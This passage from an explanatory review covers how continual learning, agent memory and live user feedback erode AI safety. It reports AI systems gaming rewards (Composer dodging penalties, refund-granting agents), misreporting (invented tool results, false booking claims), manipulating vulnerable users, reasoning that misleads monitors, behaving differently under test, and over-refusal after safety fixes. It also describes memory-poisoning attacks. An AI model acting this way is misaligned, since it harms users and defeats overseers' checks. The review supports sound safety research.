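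*SafeAnchor* reports a less favourable result for replay. Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score fell from 91.4 to 64.8 when Guo, Wu and Yiu mixed 10 per cent safety data into training on medicine, law and code, and to 43.6 when they used no safety data. Their score averages refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias, so examples of refusal might improve only part of it. The two studies also used different models and safety data, so it is hard to say how far they disagree.

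Replay also needs suitable examples, but the original alignment data is typically inaccessible, even for models whose weights anyone can download (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026, *GR-SAP*). *GR-SAP* proposes having the model generate substitute safety data, and reports that this substantially reduces the damage from fine-tuning while keeping task performance comparable. Because these examples depend on the model's own refusals, a developer would want to generate them before those refusals weaken, and any gaps in the refusals could carry over into the data.

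### Protecting particular directions in the weights

Guo, Wu and Yiu try to build something like the firewall between safety and capabilities that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative found lacking. They work with directions, which are combinations of adapter weights, instead of individual weights. They use Fisher information from 500 safety examples to find the directions that most affect the answers. On average, about eight directions per layer account for 90 per cent of the measured variation.

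During training, the method removes the part of each task gradient that lies along the protected directions:

g′ = g − VVᵀg

The columns of V are the protected directions, each of length 1. If the gradient is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), removing the part along that direction leaves (0, 4). The full method restores some of the removed part in layers that matter less to safety.

After the three rounds of training, protected directions raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score from 43.6 to 82.4. Adding the KL penalty raised it to 83.7, and adding replay triggered by a safety check raised it to 85.2. The penalty's 1.3-point gain was measured on top of protection, so it may understate the penalty's effect on its own. Average task performance was slightly lower with the full method, at 61.4 per cent compared with 62.7 for unrestricted training.

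The directions go out of date as the model changes. *SafeAnchor* recalculates them after every round, and without that step the final score was 80.1 instead of 85.2. Even with recalculation, the score fell from 91.4 to 81.6 over five rounds, about two points per round, while unrestricted training lowered it to 24.9. If the decline continued at that rate, 20 rounds would lower the score by about 40 points. But each round made three passes over 5,000 examples, so a small daily update might do less damage.

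Guo, Wu and Yiu did not include refusals of harmless requests in their safety score. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured them for another method, Safe LoRA, which projects weight changes after training. With Llama, Safe LoRA lowered attack success from 38.3 to 20.3 per cent but raised refusals of harmless prompts in OR-Bench-hard from 11.1 to 43.7 per cent. The original Llama had refused 72.4 per cent of those prompts, so the projection seems to have restored some of the model's excessive caution as well as its safety. With Mistral at the same setting, attack success rose from 69.6 to 72.4 per cent.

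Keeping a model's internal representation of refusal intact does not guarantee safe behaviour. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the direction in each model's internal activity that best separated harmful from harmless requests. In Mistral, matching left this direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.976 to the original (1 means identical), but the model fulfilled 46.7 per cent of harmful requests. Replay changed the direction more, reducing the similarity to 0.718, but the model fulfilled only 1.0 per cent of harmful requests.

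### A little character training before each redeployment

Character training is meant to give a model lasting traits instead of rules for particular requests. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic added it to the training of the Claude 3 models to encourage traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness.

The essay on language-model agents that warned of goals changing after release suggests that developers could give a continually learning model a small amount of character training before redeploying it each day. Frequent redeployment is already practical. Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) describes a process that can produce a new version of a coding model every five hours, although it uses user feedback rather than character training.

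The essay proposes the idea without testing it, and nobody seems to have published a test. The closest evidence is the triggered replay in *SafeAnchor*. After each round, a classifier checks the model's responses to 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen more than 5 per cent below its original value, *SafeAnchor* trains the model for 200 extra steps on a mixture of safety examples and current task data. This extra training accounts for the final 1.5 points of the safety score. The result shows that brief corrective training between updates can help, but the examples teach specific responses, and a few rounds are too few to show whether a character would last through months of daily changes.

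Unlike a fixed reference model, repeated character training would let developers revise the intended character whenever their policy changed. But the work is hard to automate. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in the book, the process relies on "human researchers closely checking how each trait changes the model's behavior". If the model were redeployed daily, those researchers would have to repeat their checks every day or hand them over to automated tests.

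## Agents that learn from their own experience

Many agents now write notes on the tasks they finish and consult them during later tasks, which can change their behavior without further training. The weights stay as the developer released them, so comparing them with the tested version would show no difference. Yet experiments since 2025 have found that agents carry out more harmful requests after learning from ordinary work.

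### How notes change behaviour

The loop has four steps. The agent attempts a task, which leaves a record of its actions. It then receives feedback, such as a passed software test, a customer's rating or its own assessment. The model uses the record and the feedback to write a short lesson, which it saves. When the agent gets a new task, a search program picks the saved lessons that seem most relevant and adds them to the prompt.

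Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the last step as

y = π([x; M(x)])

Here x is the new task, M(x) is the set of lessons retrieved for it, π is the model and y is its output. Without a memory, the output would be π(x). The model is the same in both cases, but adding lessons to its prompt can change what it does.

Suppose an agent that manages a website saves the lesson "When a page asks for confirmation, tick the box and carry on." The lesson helps with hundreds of routine jobs. Then someone asks the agent to delete another person's account, and its search program retrieves the lesson because the confirmation page resembles earlier ones. Without the lesson, the model might have stopped at the warning, but now it has an instruction to continue that has worked before.

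Besides saving lessons, some agents rewrite the standing instructions that appear in every prompt, and others save working code as tools. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records. The agent later reused the tool on medical records, where the ages and postcodes left behind could still identify patients.

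### Three rounds of coding practice

Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, an existing coding agent, running on the large open model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on 50 real software problems for three rounds and drew strategies from its attempts. The researchers then sent the model 160 requests for malicious software, first without the strategies and then with them in the prompt.

The refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The remaining quarter of the responses were neither refusals nor successes, because the judge's scale has intermediate scores for code that is irrelevant or only partly works. The agent also improved at its job, solving 60 per cent of 50 software problems, up from 46 per cent.

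The comparison changed two things at once. The first prompt described the model only as a helpful coding assistant. The second also told it to learn from earlier successes and use them to complete the current task. That instruction alone could make a model less likely to refuse, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from the strategies' effect.

The wording around the memories affects how often the agent refuses. When Shao and colleagues told the model to treat the memories as reference material and decide for itself, refusals rose to 66.9 per cent and attack success fell to 13.1 per cent. The agent still solved 60 per cent of the software problems. This change is easy to make, but it recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals.

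Memory may also affect honesty. In another test, Shao and colleagues gave the agent 30 tasks that required a tool they had deliberately broken. Qwen3-Coder-480B invented a result in 19 tasks without memory and in 22 with a store of about 1,300 earlier plans. GPT-4.1 did so in 18 tasks without memory and in 21 with it. Each increase is three tasks, so this is only weak evidence.

#### Choosing among several drafts

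An agent can also reorganise how it works. Shao and colleagues used a program to optimise the steps a coding system built on Qwen2.5-72B followed. The best arrangement produced three drafts and had the model choose one. The refusal rate for requests for malicious software fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent.

The model tended to choose the more detailed draft, which is rarely a refusal. If each draft independently had a 36.3 per cent chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8 per cent of the time (0.363³), close to the measured rate. Drafts for the same request probably aren't independent, so this can't be the full explanation. Asking the model to avoid unsafe drafts reduced the attack success rate only to 77.5 per cent.

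### The refund shortcut

When the feedback is a customer's rating, an agent can learn to please the customer instead of doing its job. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which Qwen2.5-72B played both the agent and the customers. The agent saved each rating and used it in later rounds. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten new queries.

The agent's behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. From then on, it associated refunds with high ratings. A single incident can therefore matter more than the number of rounds. The exact timing of the change is uncertain because each test used only ten queries.

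They use the term deployment-time reward hacking for when an agent repeats whatever scored well before, even if it harms the user or the company. To study this in a more controlled setting, they wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Each case came with six past experiences and a success rate for every available action. One agent issued a refund when asked only about the exchange policy. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to a person with a gunshot wound by offering reassurance and suggesting deep breathing. Claude 4 Sonnet told the person to call emergency services, although its memory showed low ratings for sending people to hospital.

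None of the seven models behaved unsafely without the memories. With them, GPT-5 behaved unsafely in 14 of the 40 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39, in the run for which Shao and colleagues give full counts. Telling the models to treat memories as reference material reduced the average unsafe rate from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent.

The researchers wrote the memories to encourage bad behavior, so these figures don't estimate how often a real agent would misbehave. In the customer-service cases, the prompt also defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, and a company that gave its agent such a target would be causing much of the problem.

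### Self-training that did change the weights

Shao and colleagues also tested models that had updated their own weights. In a method called Absolute Zero, one model alternates between inventing coding problems and solving them, while a program checks the answers and assigns rewards.

| Starting model | Safe responses to harmful requests | Refusals of requests for malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | not reported |
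| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

*Results in per cent before and after self-training, from Shao and colleagues. Higher is safer.*

The models' refusals were weak to begin with, and the coding models lost nearly all their refusals of malicious code. In the run that Shao and colleagues inspected, the problems the model invented for itself contained nothing harmful. The damage didn't require reinforcement learning either. When they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to imitate its own correct solutions instead, its rate of safe responses fell further, to 52.25 per cent. Earlier work also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. The decline was gradual over 200 training steps, unlike the sudden change in the refund experiment.

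A similar pattern appeared in an agent that operates a computer and sets itself increasingly difficult practice tasks. After training, it completed the unsafe action in 55.3 per cent of tests, up from 39.5 per cent. On tests involving phishing websites, the rate rose from 18.2 to 71.4 per cent. But on tests involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, the rate fell from 44.4 to 12.5 per cent. The 140 tests were spread over ten categories, so results for single categories are imprecise.

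Shao and colleagues tried to repair the self-taught version of Qwen2.5-7B by training it on 1,000 pairs of responses chosen for safety. Its rate of safe responses rose from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, recovering about 70 per cent of the earlier drop.

### Seven models that learned only from harmless tasks

Zhao and colleagues kept the weights fixed and let agents learn only from harmless tasks. In their main experiment, a system called Agent Workflow Memory extracted reusable procedures from past tasks, and the agent retrieved three items at each step. The web agents learned from 812 tasks, such as shopping and managing websites. The household agents learned from 269 tasks in a simulated home and were tested for safety on a separate set of 269 dangerous instructions.

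| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
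| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

*Attack success rate in per cent before and after adding experience from harmless tasks, from Zhao and colleagues.*

BrowserART has 100 tests, so the rise in attack success against Claude from 17 to 23 per cent is a difference of only six tests and could be due to chance. But attack success rose in all 21 comparisons, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

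To find the cause, three annotators read cases in which adding lessons had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most involved lessons about carrying out actions, which described how to finish a task but rarely when to stop. Some were generic, such as opening something and then placing an object inside. Others described actions that are usually but not always safe, such as lighting something in a house.

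In a smaller group of cases, the agent's earlier response had failed because of its format, and the lesson fixed the format. These cases made up 5 per cent of GPT-4o's changed responses on BrowserART, but 39 per cent of Claude's in the household tests. Part of the increase in the table therefore came from agents getting better at carrying out dangerous instructions they were already willing to follow.

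#### Is it the lessons or the length?

Zhao and colleagues used ReasoningBank, a memory system that keeps adding lessons to the prompt during use. Long prompts can themselves make models less reliable, so the researchers tested the effect of length by removing the lessons and expanding the standing instructions until the prompt was as long as before.

On BrowserART, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 37 per cent of the time without lessons, 51 per cent with lessons and 38 per cent with the longer instructions. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the figures were 17, 22 and 17 per cent. Across the five models tested, lessons raised the success rate by 5 to 16 percentage points, and the longer instructions raised it by no more than 3.

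Length alone therefore seems an unlikely explanation, though the control changed more than length. GPT-4o extended the instructions with clarifications and constraints while preserving the safety requirements, and these additions could have made the agents more careful. With the longer instructions, Claude's attack success rate in the household tests fell from 30.1 to 26.8 per cent. Irrelevant lessons of the same length would have been a better comparison.

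The number of lessons retrieved at a time also affected safety. In the household tests, agents that retrieved seven or nine were consistently less safe than agents that retrieved one or three. GPT-4o showed the same tendency on the web, although each lesson was harmless.

In most runs, attack success rose soon after learning began and then stayed high. Zhao and colleagues continued one run with Qwen3-32B for more than 800 steps. Its attack success rate rose only slightly over that time, from about 52 to just over 55 per cent, but it never fell back to its starting level.

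### Remembering when to refuse

A real agent will also receive harmful requests and remember how it handled them. Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the stream and controlled which experiences the agent saved. When it saved only the harmful tasks it had completed, attack success kept rising. Saving refusals held attack success down, even when the agent also saved harmful tasks it had completed.

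But GPT-4o then succeeded at noticeably fewer harmless web tasks, apparently because it refused too often. A likely reason is that the search program looks for similar tasks, so a harmless request that resembles a harmful one also retrieves the refusals. Replaying refusals during fine-tuning had the same side effect in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments.

More selective methods might partly avoid this problem. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save procedures as reusable skills. The agents handled a mix of malicious and related harmless tasks, then three harmless tasks in a new session. The agent saved unsafe skills in all 21 combinations of agent and learning method. In 15 of them, it then caused harm while doing the harmless tasks in the new session.

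The defence reduced the rate at which agents retrieved unsafe skills in the new session from 35.3 to 8.7 per cent, and the rate of harm from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent. Performance on harmless tasks during learning changed by no more than 0.4 points, so safer memory didn't make the agents much less useful on these tasks.

### Misalignment that comes from the update itself

An agent may behave unsafely after learning for reasons that have nothing to do with what it learned, since the same agent can act differently each time it attempts a task. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, address this by running each test on a pair of agents, one that has updated itself and one that hasn't. They define an agent's safety as

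J(A) = average of ψ(y, c)

For each task, ψ is 1 if the agent's behaviour y satisfies the safety constraint c, and 0 otherwise. Misalignment has emerged if J is lower after a series of updates than before. If an agent satisfies the constraint on 90 of 100 tasks before its updates and on 80 afterwards, J has fallen from 0.9 to 0.8. The paper calls the misalignment endogenous if the update process itself causes it, under ordinary pressure from users and without an attacker.

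The benchmark simulates a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, the assistant first completes five ordinary tasks and may update itself in response to feedback. Each sequence allows changes to only one thing: its standing instructions, its memory, or its tools and skills. The assistant then faces five safety tests with updating turned off. The tests all have a safe solution, and they check for breaches of privacy, invented facts, actions without permission, and rules carried over to situations where they don't belong.

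Das and colleagues tested three newer models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna. The assistants that had updated themselves completed 47.2 per cent of the test tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for those that had not. The updated assistants also failed the safety check in 316 of 720 tests, while the others never failed it.

The zero results from how the researchers selected the tests. They kept tests that the unchanged assistant passed, then had a program reword them up to five times to find failures by the updated one. A fairer comparison uses every version of every test, including those they later discarded. On these, the updated assistants failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent) and the unchanged ones in 833 (24 per cent). Even this set leans towards failures by the updated assistants, because the program was searching for them.

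In the selected tests, GPT 5.6 Luna failed least often (30 per cent) and Kimi K2.5 most often (61 per cent). Changes to tools and skills led to more failures than changes to instructions or memory. In one case, an assistant wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked to, instead of by default.

Many of the rules the assistants wrote for themselves look dangerous on first reading. Kimi K2.5 wrote that it should "Assume standard delegation thresholds" when a task needed approval. Grok 4.3 wrote a permanent rule to include full insurance numbers in all benefits and insurance paperwork. It later put those numbers and the user's bank details into a message telling a friend that the user might be late for dinner.

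That last case is less clear than it sounds, because the user had asked for the insurance and banking details. The unchanged assistant withheld them. Counting the other response as misaligned assumes that a good assistant should protect users from their own careless instructions, and not everyone would agree.

#### Watching the reasoning

Das and colleagues also tried to catch failures by monitoring the reasoning that Kimi K2.5 writes before it answers. The monitor flagged 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 per cent of the failures that came from instructions or memory, but only 55 per cent of those that came from tools and skills. The reasoning can look harmless when the fault is in a tool's code. The method also requires access to the full reasoning, which wasn't available for the other two models.

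### Memories that somebody else planted

People can also try to teach an agent bad habits deliberately. The clearest evidence from real products concerns advertising. Microsoft (2026) checked links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different prompts that 31 companies had used to try to plant promotional instructions in AI assistants' memories. The companies put the prompts behind buttons and links that offered to summarize a page, and included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. They were legitimate businesses in fields that included health, finance and law, and one sold security products.

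Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many worked. Success varied between assistants and over time, and some previously reported tricks no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. If a planted instruction does work, a test of refusals would probably miss it, because the assistant could decline every dangerous request and still steer a patient or an investor towards whoever planted the memory.

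*MemPoison* (2026) ran controlled tests on ten agents without defences, all of which completed at least 91 per cent of tasks correctly when nobody had tampered with their memories. Once poisoned memories were planted, they shifted between 55 and 67 per cent of responses towards the attacker's goal. The attacks worked better when the poisoned content arrived through a tool or another agent than when it came directly from a user.

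*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) compared five memory systems over 155 long sequences of tasks. All five were vulnerable, but the effects on later behaviour differed substantially, so the design of the memory matters as well as the model. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), agents do better on long tasks when they save and retrieve information readily, but this also gives attackers more opportunities.

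Some attacks in the literature may be easier to stop than they appear. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier demonstration that worked only if the agent saved the same malicious text hundreds of times. A memory that discarded duplicates would have prevented the attack.

#### Defences and their gaps

Copilot's defences include filtering for known attack patterns and separating the user's instructions from outside content. The separation makes sense because attacks through tools and other agents worked well in *MemPoison*. But filters designed for malicious instructions in a single conversation may not protect a memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* reports that existing defences of this kind only partly cover memory attacks.

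A defence also has to check the route by which memories enter. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Hermes, an open-source agent that updates itself. All 40 malicious items they tried to plant persisted, and the agent's security scanner blocked only one attack. The scanner offered almost no protection on that route, although a planted item might do no harm if the agent never uses it or ignores it.

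### Memories that people can read but not easily judge

Text memories have an advantage over weight updates because people can read them. Someone who found Kimi K2.5's rule about approvals could delete it straight away, and Microsoft advises users to check what their assistants remember and remove anything suspicious. An operator can also keep earlier versions of the memory store and return to one that passed its tests. Shao and colleagues recommend logging every change an agent makes to itself and testing changes before they take effect.

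Reviewing an agent's stored lessons helps only if the harm is visible in the text. In Zhao and colleagues' household experiments, one lesson, titled "Prioritize Task-Related Objects", was to avoid distractions. No reasonable reviewer would delete it. The agents became less safe because many such lessons encouraged them to finish the job, and deleting all of those lessons would also remove much of the memory's usefulness.

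Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) studies attacks in which each task and saved lesson is harmless on its own but the combination is dangerous. *OEP* (2026) considers lessons that are correct where the agent learned them but misleading elsewhere. A reviewer who checks lessons one by one could approve both kinds.

Checking every combination of lessons isn't practical. If a store holds 1,000 lessons and the agent retrieves three at a time, there are about 166 million possible sets. A reviewer would also need to know the task, because a set that is safe when the agent is booking a restaurant may not be safe when it is moving money.

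Deletion can be incomplete, as with an image cache. If the customer-service agent's operator deleted the record of the first undeserved refund, the records of later refunds it led to would remain, each with a high rating.

An operator can test the agent with its current memory store, using both harmful and harmless requests, instead of judging individual memories. Such a test would catch a general decline in refusals like the one in SE-Agent, but it could miss a planted memory that affects only one topic. Testing is also impractical when every user has a private store, and any result could be out of date after the next conversation.

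## Products trained on live user feedback

The customer-service agent that learned to grant refunds was simulated, but companies have also let the public's reactions shape real products. Microsoft has explained what went wrong with its chatbot Tay, OpenAI with an update to GPT-4o, and Cursor with its coding model Composer. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the companies themselves, and none of their accounts includes refusal rates from before and after the change.

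### Tay's day on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on 23 March 2016. Within a day, users had found a way to make it post offensive material on Twitter, and Microsoft took it offline. The account had posted more than 96,000 tweets before Microsoft suspended it, according to the encyclopedia article *Tay (chatbot)*. On 25 March the company apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) for Tay's "wildly inappropriate and reprehensible words and images".

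On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymised public data, expected it to get smarter as it talked with people, and planned to record its chats to tailor its speech to each user. Microsoft's apology doesn't explain how this worked. Tay may have updated its weights, saved people's phrases and reused them, or only responded to whatever was in the current conversation. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but did not describe the vulnerability.

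eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* offers two further clues about whether Tay learned from its users. A spokesperson said that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", and the article describes an account that began by parroting people and later produced offensive conversations of its own. Parroting requires no learning. The later posts might have involved some, though a hostile message earlier in the same exchange could also have prompted them. Tay is therefore weak evidence about online learning in the strict sense, but good evidence that strangers could control what a public chatbot posted, despite filters, user studies and stress tests.

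Tay's tweets were public, so the harm was obvious within hours, and Microsoft could end it by switching Tay off. Nine years later, OpenAI had to find a subtler problem that appeared in private conversations.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model not only flattered users but also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

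This update was a separate release rather than continuous learning. OpenAI collected ratings, used them in a new round of post-training, tested the result and then replaced one fixed model with another, so a user's rating didn't change the weights of the model they were talking to. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, all under the same name.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each response on measures including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it. The relative weights of these scores shape what the model learns. The April update added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

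Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each added 20 percentage points to the weight on user ratings would look harmless when tested separately but produce flattery together. OpenAI found that each of its changes looked beneficial when tested alone.

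OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, though, not an experimental result. The same update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the ratings.

#### Why the tests missed it

Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, which covered subjects from mathematics to personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users, and a model can flatter people while refusing malicious requests as reliably as before. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although some of OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems.

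OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. But its A/B tests partly count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that the new reward used, so a good result was weak evidence that the reward was sound. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

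After the release, OpenAI monitored usage and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI still had the old weights, so it could fully reset the model, as is done with image classifiers, but the reset could not reverse the effects of advice that people had already followed.

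OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and A/B results looked good.

### Composer, retrained every few hours

Cursor, a coding product that has gone through several rounds of faster and faster updates, comes much closer to continuous learning. SpaceX has renamed it Grok Build, according to *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026). Cursor first trained its autocomplete model, Tab, on live use, and was updating it several times a day by December 2025, according to *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025). By March 2026, Cursor was applying a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands.

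Each cycle of what Cursor calls real-time reinforcement learning takes about five hours. The company releases a version of Composer and collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it. It turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights, and tests the new version. If it finds no significant regression, it releases that version. Because the cycle is short, Composer learns almost entirely from its own recent behaviour. Older data would increase the risk of strengthening a habit past the point where it helps.

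In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, live training raised the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase by 2.28 per cent, cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent and reduced response times by 10.3 per cent. These gains are modest, and Cursor calls the feedback signal noisy. Live training supplements a much larger training effort in simulated environments. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes that effort for the next model. The company started with Kimi K2.5, a general model with 1.04 trillion weights, trained it further on code, and then used reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks.

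Composer is the closest real product to CodeBot, an imaginary assistant from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. But Composer's weights stay fixed between releases, and Cursor tests each new version before releasing it.

#### Two ways around the reward

Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing.

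This can happen even if broken calls never earn a reward. Penalising failed attempts makes further attempts less likely, and since the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, actions without a penalty become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it did not write. Clarifying questions are often appropriate, so a person reading one such conversation might not have noticed a problem. Cursor noticed the pattern by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward before the editing rate collapsed.

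Cursor argues that such exploits are more likely in live training but harder to sustain. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work isn't done. It adds that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That condition is hard to meet. Both of Composer's exploits made it less useful, so users had a reason to object, but an edit with a hidden security flaw could stay in a codebase for months and count as a success.

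#### What Cursor checks before a release

The release tests that Cursor describes also focus on usefulness. CursorBench, the main one, consists of tasks from the company's own engineers. Other tests in the technical report cover ambiguous requests, instruction following, unwanted edits, code quality and interruptions. None of the tests measures whether the model still refuses to write malware.

A five-hour cycle allows up to 33 releases a week. If Cursor compared each version only with the one before it, slow drift could go unnoticed, as it can when a reference model changes every round. A loss of 0.1 percentage points per release would add up to more than three points in a week.

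Composer may also behave differently in tests than in live use. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and then tries tricks to get a higher reward. This behavior is a good reason to train on live use, but it also weakens any test done before release. Cursor tries to limit the problem by running its evaluations on a fixed copy of the production software.

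### Learning which users to manipulate

Neither OpenAI nor Cursor has published a controlled experiment on how user feedback affects a model's safety. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran one with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from the user's point of view. The researchers then trained the model to make the best-rated behaviour more likely and the worst-rated less likely. They used the updated model in the next round, so the updates accumulated, as in online learning.

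| Situation | Opening prompts | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit, such as drug use | 76,800 | Encourage the habit |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | 12,800 | Claim that the booking worked, or steer the user away from booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | 25,600 | Leave out the drawbacks |
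| A user asks about a political topic | 12,800 | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

*The four situations in Williams and colleagues' experiment.*

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights developed it too.

#### Two users in a hundred

In these runs, every simulated user gave feedback that the model could exploit. That is unrealistic for conversations about harmful habits, because many people would value an honest warning. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that part of the experiment with a mixture of users. A minority rewarded harmful encouragement and had background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The rest seemed independent and preferred good advice.

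Even when the vulnerable group made up only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while advising everyone else properly. It did the same when it was not told that those users were gullible, so it must have told them apart from the others in some other way.

The reward favors a model that treats vulnerable users differently. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and give 1 point for encouragement and 0 for a warning, while all other users do the reverse. A model that always warns people averages 0.98 points, and one that always encourages them averages 0.02. A model that encourages only the vulnerable users and warns everyone else averages 1. The extra 0.02 is small, but the reward includes no penalty to offset it.

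Such a model would also be hard to catch with random checks. A sample of 50 conversations has a 36 per cent chance of including no vulnerable users.

#### Safeguards that failed or backfired

The researchers first tried adding examples from two public safety datasets to every round of training. Harmful encouragement fell only slightly, even when these examples made up as much as 75 per cent of the data. But the models scored better on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safeguard had worked.

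The tests were poor at detecting the problem. The model's scores often stayed the same after training, even when every user rewarded bad behaviour. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the scores matched those of the original model.

They then used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. They tested four versions: a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and one that trained the model against vetoed behaviour instead of discarding it. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

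In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather, and this subtler manipulation still earned good ratings. In the conversations about harmful habits and politics, the filter detected most of the harm, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline cases that remained.

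Asking the trained model to reason before answering almost never prevented the harm. Its written reasoning usually justified the rewarded behaviour as good for the user, so a monitor that relied on the stated motive could be misled.

#### Would real users have the same effect?

Williams and colleagues used simulated users and conversations of only one or two turns, and they admit that their set-up for advice on harmful actions was unrealistic. They did not test real people, partly for ethical reasons. Their results show what training can do when some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would do so. The 2 per cent result matters because it makes the argument depend on a small minority of users rather than typical ones.

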